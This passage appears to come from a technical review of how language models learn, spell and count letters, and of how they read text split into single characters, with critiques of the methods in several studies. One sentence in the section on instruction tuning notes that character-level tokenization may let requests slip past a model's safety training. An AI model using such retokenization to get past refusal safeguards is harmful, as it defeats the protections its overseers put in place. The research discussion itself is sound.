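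To block this clue, Sato and Sasano grouped the words for each probe by the letter before the target letter and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. If the probe for l was tested on "slip", it had not trained on any word with "sl". Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, or to 57.8% when they grouped words by the letter after the target. Sato and Sasano interpret the drop as the contribution of sound and meaning, but the split also blocks some grammatical clues. In the probe for y, all words with "ly" are in one group, so adverbs in the training data can no longer help with adverbs in the test data.

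To measure the effect of grammar separately, they removed word endings from the training text and trained again. Removing inflections, so that "walked" becomes "walk", lowered accuracy to 58.2%. Also removing endings such as "-ly", "-ful" and "-tion" lowered it to 57.3%. Some of this drop may come from the test itself, because words such as "books", whose final s is easy to predict, disappear from the vocabulary.

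The size of the drop is also uncertain because Sato and Sasano compare both results with 61.2, the whole-word score, but their description of these runs mentions a BPE tokenizer. If they used one, the proper comparison is with 66.7, and the losses are 8.5 and 9.4 points instead of 3.0 and 3.9. In either case, the probe stayed well above 50%, so word endings are only part of the explanation.

### Spellings written out in the text

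Some training text shows how words are spelled. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette et al., 2022) gives the examples of alphabetical lists, typos, dictionaries with pronunciation guides, and words written with dashes or spaces between the letters.

*The "spelling miracle"* sketches how a model might use a few explicit spellings to work out others. A model that has learned how "the" is spelled, and that "this" often comes shortly after "the" in alphabetical lists, could infer that "this" probably begins with t and may well have h as its second letter. Rhymes in song lyrics could help with word endings, but not reliably, since a model that knows how "beat" is spelled and finds it rhyming with "complete" might wrongly conclude that "complete" ends in "eat". The post presents this as a vague idea, and nobody has shown that training works this way.

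If alphabetical lists mattered much, first letters should stand out, as they did for Hiraoka and Inui but hardly for Kaushal and Mahowald.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far learning explicit spellings carries over to other words. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, on words followed by their letters, then tested it on different words. In one version they trained the whole model, and in the other they froze the part that reads the input. Compared with the partly frozen version, training the whole model raised accuracy on rare words from 65% to 90%, but made almost no difference on the most common words (66% to 68%). Rare words consist of several tokens, and the same tokens appear in other words in the training examples. Most of the common words are single tokens, so a word held back for testing never appears in those examples. T5 had learned the spellings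 of the tokens it was trained on, but this hardly helped it spell other tokens.

If pretraining works in a similar way, the corpus would have to contain explicit spellings of most tokens, not just a few. Larger models may generalize better, or they may have been trained on more explicit spellings. In the same study, PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, spelled more than 99% of English words correctly after 20 examples. It spelled 63% of Thai words correctly, and Thai was much rarer in its training data.

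Spelling mistakes are another kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues asked image generators that used T5 to read the prompt to draw words on signs. For 23 irregular verbs such as "fought", the generators wrongly added "-ed", as in "fighted", in 11% of the images. Generators that received the individual characters never did this. T5 seems to have supplied the verb's meaning and tense, which the generator combined by the usual rule.

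Other mistakes, such as "accomidate" for "accommodate", followed the sound of the word. Liu and colleagues suspect that pronunciation guides caused these. But people also often misspell words the way they sound, so the model may have learned such spellings from ordinary misspellings.

Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they did not remove word lists or spelling rules from their corpus. Some of what they attribute to meaning and grammar could therefore come from explicit spellings. Filtering out lists, rhymes and spelled-out words and training the same model again would test this directly.

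### Why letter skills appear late

Information about letters builds up gradually in the embeddings. Sato and Sasano's probe was already right 61.4% of the time at the first of five checkpoints during nanoGPT's training, and 66.7% of the time by the end. Learning to use letters in a task can look much more abrupt.

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, begin with an explanation for why letters are hard to learn. People hardly ever mention the letters in a word because any reader can see them, just as they seldom write down other obvious facts. Cosma and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information. If C is a word's spelling and X is the text around it, the mutual information is

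I(X; C) = E [ log ( p(x, c) / ( p(x) p(c) ) ) ]

which measures how much the context reveals about the spelling. They argue that in ordinary text this is close to zero.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't support that. A spelling identifies a word, so the context reveals as much about the spelling as about the word, which is often quite a lot. After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" becomes more likely, and so do its letters. But ordinary text lacks passages that connect the token for a whole word with the tokens for its letters, and the informal argument still makes sense if it is read as a claim about those missing passages.

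Cosma and colleagues tested how fast a model learns when such passages are plentiful. They made up vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words, each a random string of four, six or eight letters, and trained models on 19 tasks with sentences of 16 random words. Seven tasks involve only whole words, such as reversing their order. The other twelve involve letters, such as deleting every r or writing each word backwards. Every intact word is a single token, but an altered word has no token of its own and appears as separate characters. To solve the letter tasks, the model has to learn which characters belong to which token.

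The models learned the word tasks early. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. Larger vocabularies and longer words delayed the rise. The table shows the training step at which the rise began for four-letter words. Model sizes exclude the embeddings.

| Model size | 8,192 words | 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | not within 750,000 | not within 750,000 |
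| 45 million parameters | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million parameters | 81,000 | 110,000 |

The smallest model did not learn the letter tasks even though it received each of their 8,192 words roughly 59,000 times. (Each step covers 64 sentences of 16 words, and twelve of the 19 tasks involve letters.) The training settings may be partly responsible. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was 0.00001, a sixtieth of the rate Sato and Sasano used for nanoGPT. The comparisons between rows and columns are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

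Some of the suddenness could also come from the scoring, which counts an answer only if every character is right. Writing a sentence of 16 four-letter words backwards takes 64 correct letters. If each letter is right 90% of the time, the whole answer is right about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). At 95% per letter this rises to 4%, and at 99% to 53%. Steady improvement on single letters would look like a sudden jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but they cite earlier evidence that less strict measures show the jump at the same point.

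In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained models on an artificial language in which each thing can have only certain properties (a man can walk, for instance, but a telephone can't). They compare learning these links to percolation, a process in which points are connected at random. At first only small clusters form, but beyond a certain number of connections, most points suddenly belong to one large cluster. In their account, a model's abilities improve abruptly when it has learned enough links to reach such a threshold.

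Cosma and colleagues apply the same idea, with tokens as the things and letters as their properties. For a vocabulary of V words with k letters each, the jump should come after a number of steps proportional to √(V × k). When they rescaled their training curves by this quantity, the jumps for different vocabularies lined up. The table roughly fits this prediction. Doubling the vocabulary delays the jump by a factor of 1.44 for the middle model and 1.36 for the largest, compared with the predicted √2, or about 1.41.

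The formula fits well, but that doesn't establish the explanation behind it. In Lubana and colleagues' language, things of the same kind share properties, so a model can infer links it has never encountered. The words in Cosma and colleagues' vocabularies are random strings, so the letters of one can't be inferred from the letters of another, and it isn't clear what a large cluster would contribute. Cosma and colleagues measured only how well the models did the tasks. Probing the embeddings during training could show whether information about the letters also appears suddenly.

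Sato and Sasano also trained the 10-million-parameter model on Wikipedia sentences, using the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, and it never learned the letter tasks. This is unsurprising, because those tokenizers have 50,000 and 32,000 tokens and the model had already failed with 8,192 artificial words. The result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, such as PaLM, which could spell English almost perfectly by 2022. The researchers also note that larger models may rely on different clues from nanoGPT, and that other languages and scripts may provide different clues from English.

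## Spelling a token out and counting its letters

Open models with about 7 billion parameters can usually spell a word like "language", but they do little better than guessing if they have to say immediately how many a's it contains. To spell the word, a model needs its letters one at a time and in order, while counting the a's requires all of them at once, in any order.

### Fetching one letter at a time

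Hiraoka and Inui tested spelling in four open models: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B. They used only single tokens of at least five lowercase letters, and no words split across tokens, because a split such as token + s would reveal the last letter. Each prompt contained three worked examples such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right.

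LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly and Amber 58.9%, with the other two models in between. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and the fifth letter more than 70% of the time. Long tokens were hardly more difficult than short ones, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in particular tokens whose spelling the model hasn't learned well. If each letter instead had an independent 1% chance of error, a model would spell 95% of five-letter tokens correctly but only 87% of fourteen-letter ones.

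Since the embeddings gave mainly the first letter, Hiraoka and Inui looked for the others in the layers above. They trained probes to predict the next letter from the model's hidden state as it spelled a token. For example, once the model had written the "t o" of "token", a probe had to predict the k from the hidden state at the o. They trained a separate probe for every layer and each of the first five letters. In most of the models, accuracy was moderate in the early layers, fell, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer, which in LLaMA3-8B was about 45% of the way through the network. By the last layer, the probes were about as accurate as the model's own spelling.

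The two ends of this curve are less informative than the jump. In the last layers, the hidden state has to contain the next letter because the model is about to write it, so a high probe score there mostly remeasures how well the model spells. In the first layers, the state at the o still consists largely of the letter o. A probe can guess the next letter fairly well from that alone, because some letters often follow others.

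Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the middle and later layers reconstruct the letters. But they probed the o's position, not the word's. The word's hidden state might have contained all five letters in much earlier layers, with attention copying the k to the o's position only at the breakthrough layer. That would produce the same curve. Probing the word's position for each letter, layer by layer, would show which account is right.

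### Attention and neurons at the breakthrough

The attention weights are compatible with delivery. For 1,000 tokens that each model could spell, Hiraoka and Inui measured how much attention went back to the word while the model spelled it, averaged over the attention heads that work in parallel in each layer. In three of the four models, the layer with the most attention to the word was also the breakthrough layer. Amber was the exception, and they suggest that it relies more on the wider context because its embeddings contain so little about letters. The match is only a correlation, since they did not test whether blocking this attention makes spelling fail.

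They also looked for individual neurons that contribute to spelling. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP, and its activation is the number it outputs. To score a neuron's contribution to the correct letter, they raised its activation *w* from zero to its actual value *w̄* in 20 equal steps and added up the effect on the letter's probability *P*:

score = (*w̄* / 20) × Σ ∂*P*/∂*w*, with the derivative taken at *w* = *k* × *w̄* / 20 for *k* = 1, …, 20

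The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the activation, so the sum approximates how much *P* changes as the neuron goes from off to its normal level. If *P* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 over that range, the score is about 0.3.

Hiraoka and Inui identified the top 1% of neurons for each of 1,000 tokens, then kept only the neurons that made the top 1% for at least 75% of the tokens. These neurons formed two clusters, one in the middle layers and one near the end of the network. Those for the first letter were mostly in the middle, loosely in line with the breakthrough, and those for later letters were mostly near the end. When they switched off the 100 most influential neurons for a given letter position in LLaMA3-8B, accuracy fell only a little for the first two letters and considerably more from the third letter on.

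Hiraoka and Inui call these "knowledge neurons", but they probably don't store spellings, because of how they were selected. A neuron that stored the spelling of "orange" would matter for few other tokens, so the 75% rule would discard it. The neurons that pass matter for most words, so they probably have a more general function, such as tracking the position in the word or raising the probability of single letters relative to whole words. The analysis doesn't locate the spelling of any particular word.

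### Counting in a single pass

Datta and colleagues tested whether twelve models could count letters without first spelling out the word. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the model's answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing among the three would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the versions trained to follow instructions scored around 40%. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than those with 2 or 3 billion.

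Most of the models gave answers that depended little on the word. The base versions of Gemma and Qwen answered "1" to nearly everything, while LLaMA's answers were spread almost evenly over the three counts, whatever the word was. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2".

These habits explain some results that might otherwise seem to be about the letters themselves. Qwen and Gemma did worse on letters that both start and end a word, on vowels, and on words made of many tokens. A letter at both ends occurs at least twice, so "1" is always wrong. Vowels often repeat, and words with many tokens tend to be long, so high counts are probably more common in those cases too. LLaMA, which had no fixed answer, stayed near chance in all these conditions.

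The probes did much better than the models. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues compared three positions:

| Position of the hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | Count within that token | Over 90% in the first layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% in every layer |

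The model produces its answer at the last of these positions. Some of the information is lost before it gets there, but the loss seems too small to explain why only a third of the answers are right.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, using 1,000 words without the letter and 1,000 words for each higher number of occurrences that had enough examples. For a rare letter such as q, the probe may only have to choose between zero and one, so guessing would be right half the time. The published figures average over all letters, so part of the probes' lead over the models comes from easier questions. Word length may also have helped the probes, as it did in the controls by Acharya and colleagues.

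### Stock answers in the last layers

Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, to find where in the model the wrong count becomes more probable than the right one. The table shows the average number of percentage points by which each late component widened the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
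|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | close to 0 |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

They call these components a negative circuit. But on prompts that the model gets wrong, the gap has to open somewhere, and a simpler description than suppression for Qwen is that the last layers raise the probability of "1" on every prompt. That would make a correct answer less likely when the count is 2 or 3 and more likely when it is 1. Running the same analysis on words where the answer is 1 would show whether these layers raise the probability of "1" in general or lower the probability of whichever count is correct.

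The patching experiments found no single attention head that carries the count from the word to the answer. The effects were spread over many layers, and patching a head mostly restored less than 5% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. For one head in Qwen's last layer, the restored fraction was negative, at about −10% to −15%. This is independent evidence that at least one late component pushes the model away from the right answer on some prompts.

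It is unclear how much this applies to the failures. Datta and colleagues patched only pairs of prompts in which the model already favoured the right count on the clean prompt. A model that nearly always answers "1" will meet this condition mostly on words where 1 is correct, as in their example of the a's in "apple". The experiment therefore traces how the model comes to favour a right answer, but doesn't show that it gets other words wrong by finishing a count and then giving a stock answer instead.

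### The probe may do the counting

Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the correct answer internally but fail to output it. The probes show only that the count can be decoded, which is a weaker claim because a linear probe can do the adding itself.

Suppose the hidden state at the end of "strawberry" contains three separate numbers for the r's in str, aw and berry, namely *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₃ = 2, but no total. A probe can learn to give each possible count *c* the score

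score(*c*) = *c* × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − *c*²/2

For the counts 0 to 4, the scores are 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so the probe answers 3. The probe is linear because it only multiplies the *x*'s by fixed weights and adds the results. This addition happens in the probe, so the model doesn't need to do it. The probes in the study have no constant term, but any part of the hidden state that hardly varies from word to word could supply the *c*²/2.

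The probe's task is also easier than the model's. A probe for r only counts r's, while the model has to identify the letter from the prompt, pick it out from everything else it represents about the word, add up the occurrences and turn the total into a digit. The hidden states could contain all the information needed to count the letter even if the model hasn't learned the later steps.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that the count is present in a form that the output doesn't use, which would explain the errors without suppression or a missing sum. The logit of "3" is high when the hidden state points in a similar direction to the row for "3" in the model's final matrix. On prompts asking how many animals of one kind a passage mentions, Garcia compared the rows for numbers with the direction along which a probe reads the count. The cosine between them, which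 would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was never larger than 0.032 and averaged about what random directions would give. For a probe that reads the token the model is about to write, the cosine was 0.115.

On a character-counting task, Qwen3-8B was right 49.3% of the time when it had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, while a probe was right 96.8% of the time. Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for these digits, which raised accuracy to 98.0%. Nine trained rows applied to the final hidden state are themselves a linear probe, so the result confirms that the count can be decoded at the answer position but doesn't show whether the model had already added it up. With the same retrained rows, the model scored 0% on the animal task when it could choose any token and write freely.

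Retraining a small part of the attention layers worked better. After training on a mixture of counting and addition, the model was correct 83.1% of the time in ordinary generation. This shows that a model of this size can learn to count in one pass, but not that it was already counting before the extra training.

Garcia's logit-lens results also give little support to the idea that the last layers strongly suppress correct answers. At the position where the model answers, the correct number ranked above the other numbers on 41.6% of the animal prompts at the best layer and 38.6% at the last layer. The drop should be larger if the last layers mainly overrode correct answers. Garcia used a different model and task from Datta and colleagues, so these results weaken the case for suppression as a general explanation but don't refute it for Qwen2.5 and LLaMA.

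### Why one study finds letters late and the other early

Hiraoka and Inui report that embeddings do not encode a token's characters beyond the first, while Datta and colleagues find letter counts in the earliest layers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies test for different information in different parts of the model.

"Listen" and "silent" contain each letter the same number of times, so all of Datta and colleagues' probes should give the same answers for both. Hiraoka and Inui's probes should give different answers at four of the five positions they tested. A model can count a word's letters from a hidden state that doesn't contain their order, but it needs the order to spell the word. The two studies also probe different places in the input. Datta and colleagues probe the word's tokens, where information about its letters should be easiest to find. In the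 layers after the embeddings, Hiraoka and Inui probe the position where the model predicts the next letter, which information from the word can reach only through attention.

The kind of probe also matters. Hiraoka and Inui used a small three-layer network on the embeddings because, according to a footnote, a linear classifier could not extract the letters. This limit probably doesn't hold for all embeddings, since MW and JB found first letters in GPT-J's embeddings with linear probes. Datta and colleagues also used linear probes, but on hidden states, and the first layers may have put the information into a simpler form. A non-linear probe can compute more of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has the letters in a form its own layers can easily use.

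The explanation that seems to fit both studies best is that the early states at a word contain a good deal of information about which letters it has and less about their order. When the model spells a word, attention retrieves the information for one letter, the model writes that letter, and the process repeats. Counting in one pass requires the model to collect all the relevant letters and convert them into a number, which models of this size seem to have learned to do badly.

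### Counting whole words

Many models have trouble counting the words in a list, even though every item is visible, so hidden letters are probably not the only difficulty.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models to count the word "apple" in a list where it appeared ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe predicted the true count almost perfectly from the first layer on. But the probe was trained and tested on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and each additional apple made the prompt one token longer. Models have information about each token's position, so the probe may have based its predictions on the prompt's length instead of a count.

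In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gives 12 as the leading number before a certain late MLP and 8 after it, for every list length tested from 8 to 15. When Venkatesh set this MLP's output to zero, some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, but none became correct. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced a late MLP's output with its average on lists of different words. The model had answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, and with the replacement it answered 11, 11 and 13. These late MLPs therefore cause part of the error. But if the model had a correct count before the late MLP changed it, removing that MLP's output should have revealed the count, and in the 1B model it never did.

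*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) found a similar gap in seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. Llama-3.1-70B usually gave too low a number, and OLMo 2-32B tended to answer with one of a few numbers in the middle of the range. Splitting the items into more tokens did not make the task harder. All seven models did better on lists of random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item, although random strings may also be easier to tell apart.

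When the models were wrong, a probe still read the right count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Position may again have helped the probe. On Qwen2.5-32B, a probe trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about ten for every longer list, so it had not found a general measure of quantity. Ait Hou and colleagues say that being able to read a count from a model does not prove that the model uses it to produce its output.

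They also tried to undo the error by reversing the output of a late MLP and halving its size. In Qwen2.5-32B, this corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Under a stricter protocol, the same change corrected about 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in that model but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Late layers evidently influence the number a model gives, but no single common fault seems to hide a correct count.

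### Spelling and editing benchmarks in 2026

CUTE, a benchmark by Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), tests spelling separately from other operations on characters. It asks models to spell words, to say whether a word contains a letter, and to insert, delete, swap or replace characters. Some versions use random strings, and others use whole words in place of characters. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports results for what appear to be five models with ordinary tokenizers, and for models that read single bytes. The table shows the percentage correct for the best-scoring model with an ordinary tokenizer.

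| Operation | On the characters of a word | On the characters of a random string | On the words of a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling out | 81.8 | 99.8 | – |
| Deletion | 41.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Insertion | 31.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 |

The model can clearly insert and delete, but it fails when the characters are inside an ordinary word. Ordinary words are harder than random strings because tokenizers cut random strings into much smaller tokens, which leaves more of their characters visible. The model also spells most words correctly, so it could probably get far more than 31.5% of insertions right if it spelled the word out, made the change and joined the letters again.

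Larger models show the same unevenness. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B with thinking turned off, so that it answered without first writing out its reasoning. It scored 75.2% on CUTE overall, with 83.8% on whether a word contains a letter, 67.5% on deletion and 21.2% on insertion. With thinking on, its insertion score rose to about 85%, though that figure may come from a different test suite.

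Thinking does not help with every character task. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When Qwen3.6-27B judged whether strings were palindromes with four worked examples in the prompt, thinking lowered its score from 95.2% to 88.6%, mainly because the model rejected more true palindromes. Without examples, thinking raised its score from 91.9% to 95.5%. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without thinking on the four easiest tasks.

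In SyntaxBench's counting task, models give the length of a word, not the number of times one letter occurs. When the prompt had no worked examples, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With thinking, it fell only from 100% to 75%. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to tokenization, but words with more tokens are also longer, and the letters in a longer word are harder to count with or without tokenization. Random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, but they were also shorter. On average in the benchmark, four tokens cover about 13 letters of an English word but only 8 of a random string.

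The better evidence comes from comparing English words with random strings of the same length. Over all tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. A model can't have learned the spelling of a random string beforehand, so these strings are probably easier because they are split into smaller tokens. One task, copying the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, remained almost unsolved, with a best score of 6.75%.

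Comparisons with and without thinking also depend on whether switching thinking off stops the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested this on models with an official switch, using benchmarks other than spelling tests. Of the 600 outputs that human annotators reviewed, 402 contained some text before the answer. If this also happens on spelling tests, visible steps helped with some of the answers scored as "without thinking", and the true benefit of written reasoning may be larger than the published gap.

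There is less evidence on the leading closed models, and it is older. SyntaxBench leaves them out. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, from November 2025, includes screenshots of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, which show that misspelled and invented words could still cause errors. But the paper selected these examples from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how often the models failed, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

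### Why writing the letters first helps

Spelling a word out turns one difficult step into several easier ones. The model makes a full pass through its layers for each letter and has to retrieve only that letter, which then becomes a separate token in the text.

After spelling out a token, the model still has to count the letters, and results on lists show that having the items visible is not enough for an accurate count. When Ait Hou and colleagues told models to write out the items before giving the number, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B were right on 98% to 100% of lists with 10 to 15 items, and OLMo 2-32B on 97% to 100%. The items had been visible from the start, so writing them out must have helped with the counting itself. If the model keeps a running count, it only has to add one at each step and copy the last number into its answer, instead of producing a total from many positions at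 once.

Training a model to reason in writing doesn't guarantee that it will do this. In the same study, a version of Qwen 32B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 45% on lists of common words when prompted for just the number. It made the same errors on odd-length lists as the ordinary Qwen model.

The count can also be wrong because the model misspelled the word when writing it out. If a prompt contains "strawberrry", with an extra r, and the model writes out the usual spelling, a correct count of those letters will give three r's instead of four.

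## Reading words that arrive as separate characters

A model that spells out "natural" turns one token into seven letters. The reverse problem is recognizing the word when its letters arrive as seven separate tokens. Ordinary training doesn't seem to prepare models for this, because the tokenizer always produces the standard tokens, but many can do it anyway.

Three kinds of input give a model unfamiliar tokens, and findings about one don't automatically hold for the others.

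| Input | Example | What differs from the usual input |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens | n + a + t + u + r + a + l | Only the tokens |
| Changed characters | naturql | The letters, and with them the tokens |
| Scrambled letters | nautral | The order of the letters, and with it the tokens |

Anyone can send a model a typo, but the alignment research agenda *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* points out that users of closed models can't choose how the provider tokenizes their text. The evidence on how models read the same text split into different tokens therefore comes from open models.

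### The same text in different tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reading. Each model received the questions in standard tokenization, character-level tokenization, and a random tokenization that splits standard tokens into smaller valid ones. The table shows what percentage of its usual score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

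| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

These percentages make the weaker models look better than they are, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing also earns points. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, character-level tokenization lowered OLMo's accuracy from 85.4% to 36.4%. OLMo kept 43% of its score, but only 19% of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing: (36.4 − 25) / (85.4 − 25). Qwen kept 95% of its lead on the same questions.

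Larger models lose less accuracy when each character is a separate token. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) fell from 58.9% to 24.0%, the 8-billion model from 93.2% to 86.8%, and the 32-billion model from 95.6% to 93.0%. The models didn't mention the odd tokenization in their written answers or rewrite the problem in normal tokens before solving it, so whatever makes the text intelligible must mostly happen inside the network.

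### Gains and losses on letter tasks

With character-level tokenization, a model no longer has to retrieve the letters of a word, so letter tasks should be easier. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this for Llama-3.1-8B on some tasks. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting how often a word's most common letter appears, and from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words whose first letters form a given acronym. It still got more than a quarter of the counts wrong even when given every letter separately, which fits the evidence from lists that counting is itself difficult.

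The biggest gain from separate characters was in choosing the right description of a piece of code from four options, where accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. This is hard to explain. What a program does seldom depends on how its words are spelled, and on ten of the eleven multiple-choice benchmarks Llama lost between 13 and 24 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model may benefit from more direct access to the spelling, but they ran these tasks only on Llama, so the result needs repeating on other models. (They also raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, but by grouping the digits in threes from the right, not by separating them.)

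All three models scored lower on CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and editing operations, when the text arrived as separate characters. Qwen fell from 70.0% to 61.2%, Llama from 68.0% to 52.7%, and OLMo from 55.3% to 49.6%. One possible reason is that CUTE also includes operations on whole words, which separate characters don't help with. Another is that the instructions were split too, and seeing the letters is of little use if the model misreads the instructions. Splitting only the word in question would show how much splitting the instructions matters.

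### What instruction tuning adds

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, respond very differently to separate characters. Zheng and colleagues compared OLMo 2 and Llama models at successive stages of training. At most about 32% of the words a base model wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one base model gave an on-topic but barely readable reply. It said it was glad to hear that the user liked having guests, but wrote "aam" for "am" and "tio" for "to". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on instructions paired with good responses.

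To find out which part of this stage matters, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model in several ways. They then gave each version instructions tokenized one character at a time and measured the share of common words in its output.

| Fine-tuning data | Output |
|---|---|
| Instructions and responses in a chat template | Fluent (79% common words) |
| The same, with training on the instruction text as well | Fluent |
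| Plain question-and-answer labels in place of the chat template | Fluent |
| Instruction and response joined without labels | Incoherent (7%) |
| Chat template around two parts of a single response | Mostly incoherent (18%) |

Labels alone are not enough, because the base models in the first comparison also received question-and-answer labels and failed. The model that had learned the chat template from divided responses failed too. A model apparently needs training on real pairs of instruction and response, with a clear marker between them.

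Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that both kinds of model understand the separate characters but treat them as misspelled text. In their account, a base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings of its own, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to respond fluently however the instruction is written.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two simple tasks. In the first, the model had to repeat a word given in separate characters and correct any typos. The base model was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the second, the model was given a misspelled word in standard tokenization and the correctly spelled word in separate characters, and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

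These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. A model can repeat a word by copying its letters without understanding it. Scores near 50% show that the models couldn't tell the two kinds of input apart, but this would also happen if they were bad at this type of question. Testing the models with both words in standard tokenization would help check for that.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that the tolerance starts to develop before instruction tuning. They took programming problems, split them into alternative tokens, and measured how far this shifted the hidden state **h** at the end of the prompt in OLMo-2-7B:

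shift = **h** (alternative tokens) − **h** (standard tokens)

During pretraining, the average shift shrank in the layers they examined, except the last, where it grew. The model's success on the retokenized problems rose slowly during pretraining and jumped with supervised fine-tuning. But its success on normally tokenized problems jumped then too, so much of the improvement may reflect better programming ability. Together, the two studies suggest that pretraining teaches a model to treat different splits of a text alike, and that instruction tuning lets it express this in a readable answer. The model may still answer requests it should refuse, because safety training may not carry over to the unusual tokens.

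### Word recovery

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models first put the separate characters back together into words, rather than working with the characters all the way through. Yang, Yang and colleagues call this process word recovery.

Their method resembles the logit lens. They feed the model a text in separate characters and take the hidden state at each character after a given layer. They compare this state with every row of the embedding table and note the five tokens that match best. If "natural" is among the five at some position, the model has apparently recovered that token, although it never received it. The recovery score for layer ℓ is

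R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

where T is the set of tokens in the text's standard tokenization, and P(ℓ) is the set of all tokens that appear among the best five at any position. Suppose the text is "What is natural gas?", with five standard tokens including the question mark. If all of them except "natural" turn up, the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

The formula also counts a token that appears in the wrong place, such as "gas" at a letter of "What", so Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a token only when it appeared at one of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

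In Gemma-2-9B, the score rises quickly in the early layers and stays high. Llama-3.2-3B recovers words in two stages, about a quarter of them in the early layers and most of the rest much later. Longer words are generally harder to recover. This is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where the highest score falls from 86% for two-letter tokens to 39% for tokens of five or more letters.

The highest score in any layer is a poor guide to how well a model copes, as the results for ARC-Easy show.

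| Model | Highest recovery score (%) | Accuracy, standard tokens (%) | Accuracy, separate characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 96.8 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 95.6 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9 | 88.6 | 52.8 |

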